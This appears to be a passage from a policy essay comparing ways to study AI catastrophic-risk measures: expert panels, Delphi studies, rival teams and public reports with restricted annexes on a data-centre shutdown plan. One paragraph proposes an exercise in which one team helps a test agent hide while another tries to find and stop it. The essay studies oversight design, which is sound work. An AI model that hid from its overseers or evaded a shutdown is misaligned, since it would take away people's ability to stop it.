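A single expert panel suits questions with one answer that specialists can check, such as whether a data centre would keep running after the grid supply failed. It gives officials one document to respond to, as the Physical Society's panel did. It works less well for questions of value or subjects that change quickly, because members may agree on vague wording to avoid a split.

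Where there is little to measure, researchers sometimes use a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and then revise their own. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) used this method with 24 American experts to find the most promising laws and policies. It can quickly narrow a long list of legal measures, but it can't test practical steps, such as whether a technician will find the right cable. Experts who have read the same papers may also share the same mistake.

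Two competing teams make more sense when the opponent adapts. One team would try to find and stop a test agent while the other helped it hide, and referees would record how many hours it took. Rival teams can also estimate the same quantity separately, which might have exposed the disagreement over how much fuel a city contains long before the dispute over soot. But the choice of teams can bias the result. In 1976 the CIA invited a group of outside hawks, known as Team B, to write a rival estimate of Soviet strategic aims, and many of its claims about Soviet weapons later proved exaggerated. Competing teams work best when a test can settle which one was right.

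A public report with a restricted annex suits a shutdown plan, provided that the office under study does not decide what to cut. The Office of Technology Assessment partly met this condition. Under the 1972 law, its bipartisan board decided what to withhold beyond what national security law already restricted. A new study could appoint a referee with a security clearance and no stake in the option to rule on each disputed passage by a fixed date. The people who would carry out the plan also need the annex, but most data centre technicians have no security clearance, so someone would have to write a version they are allowed to read.
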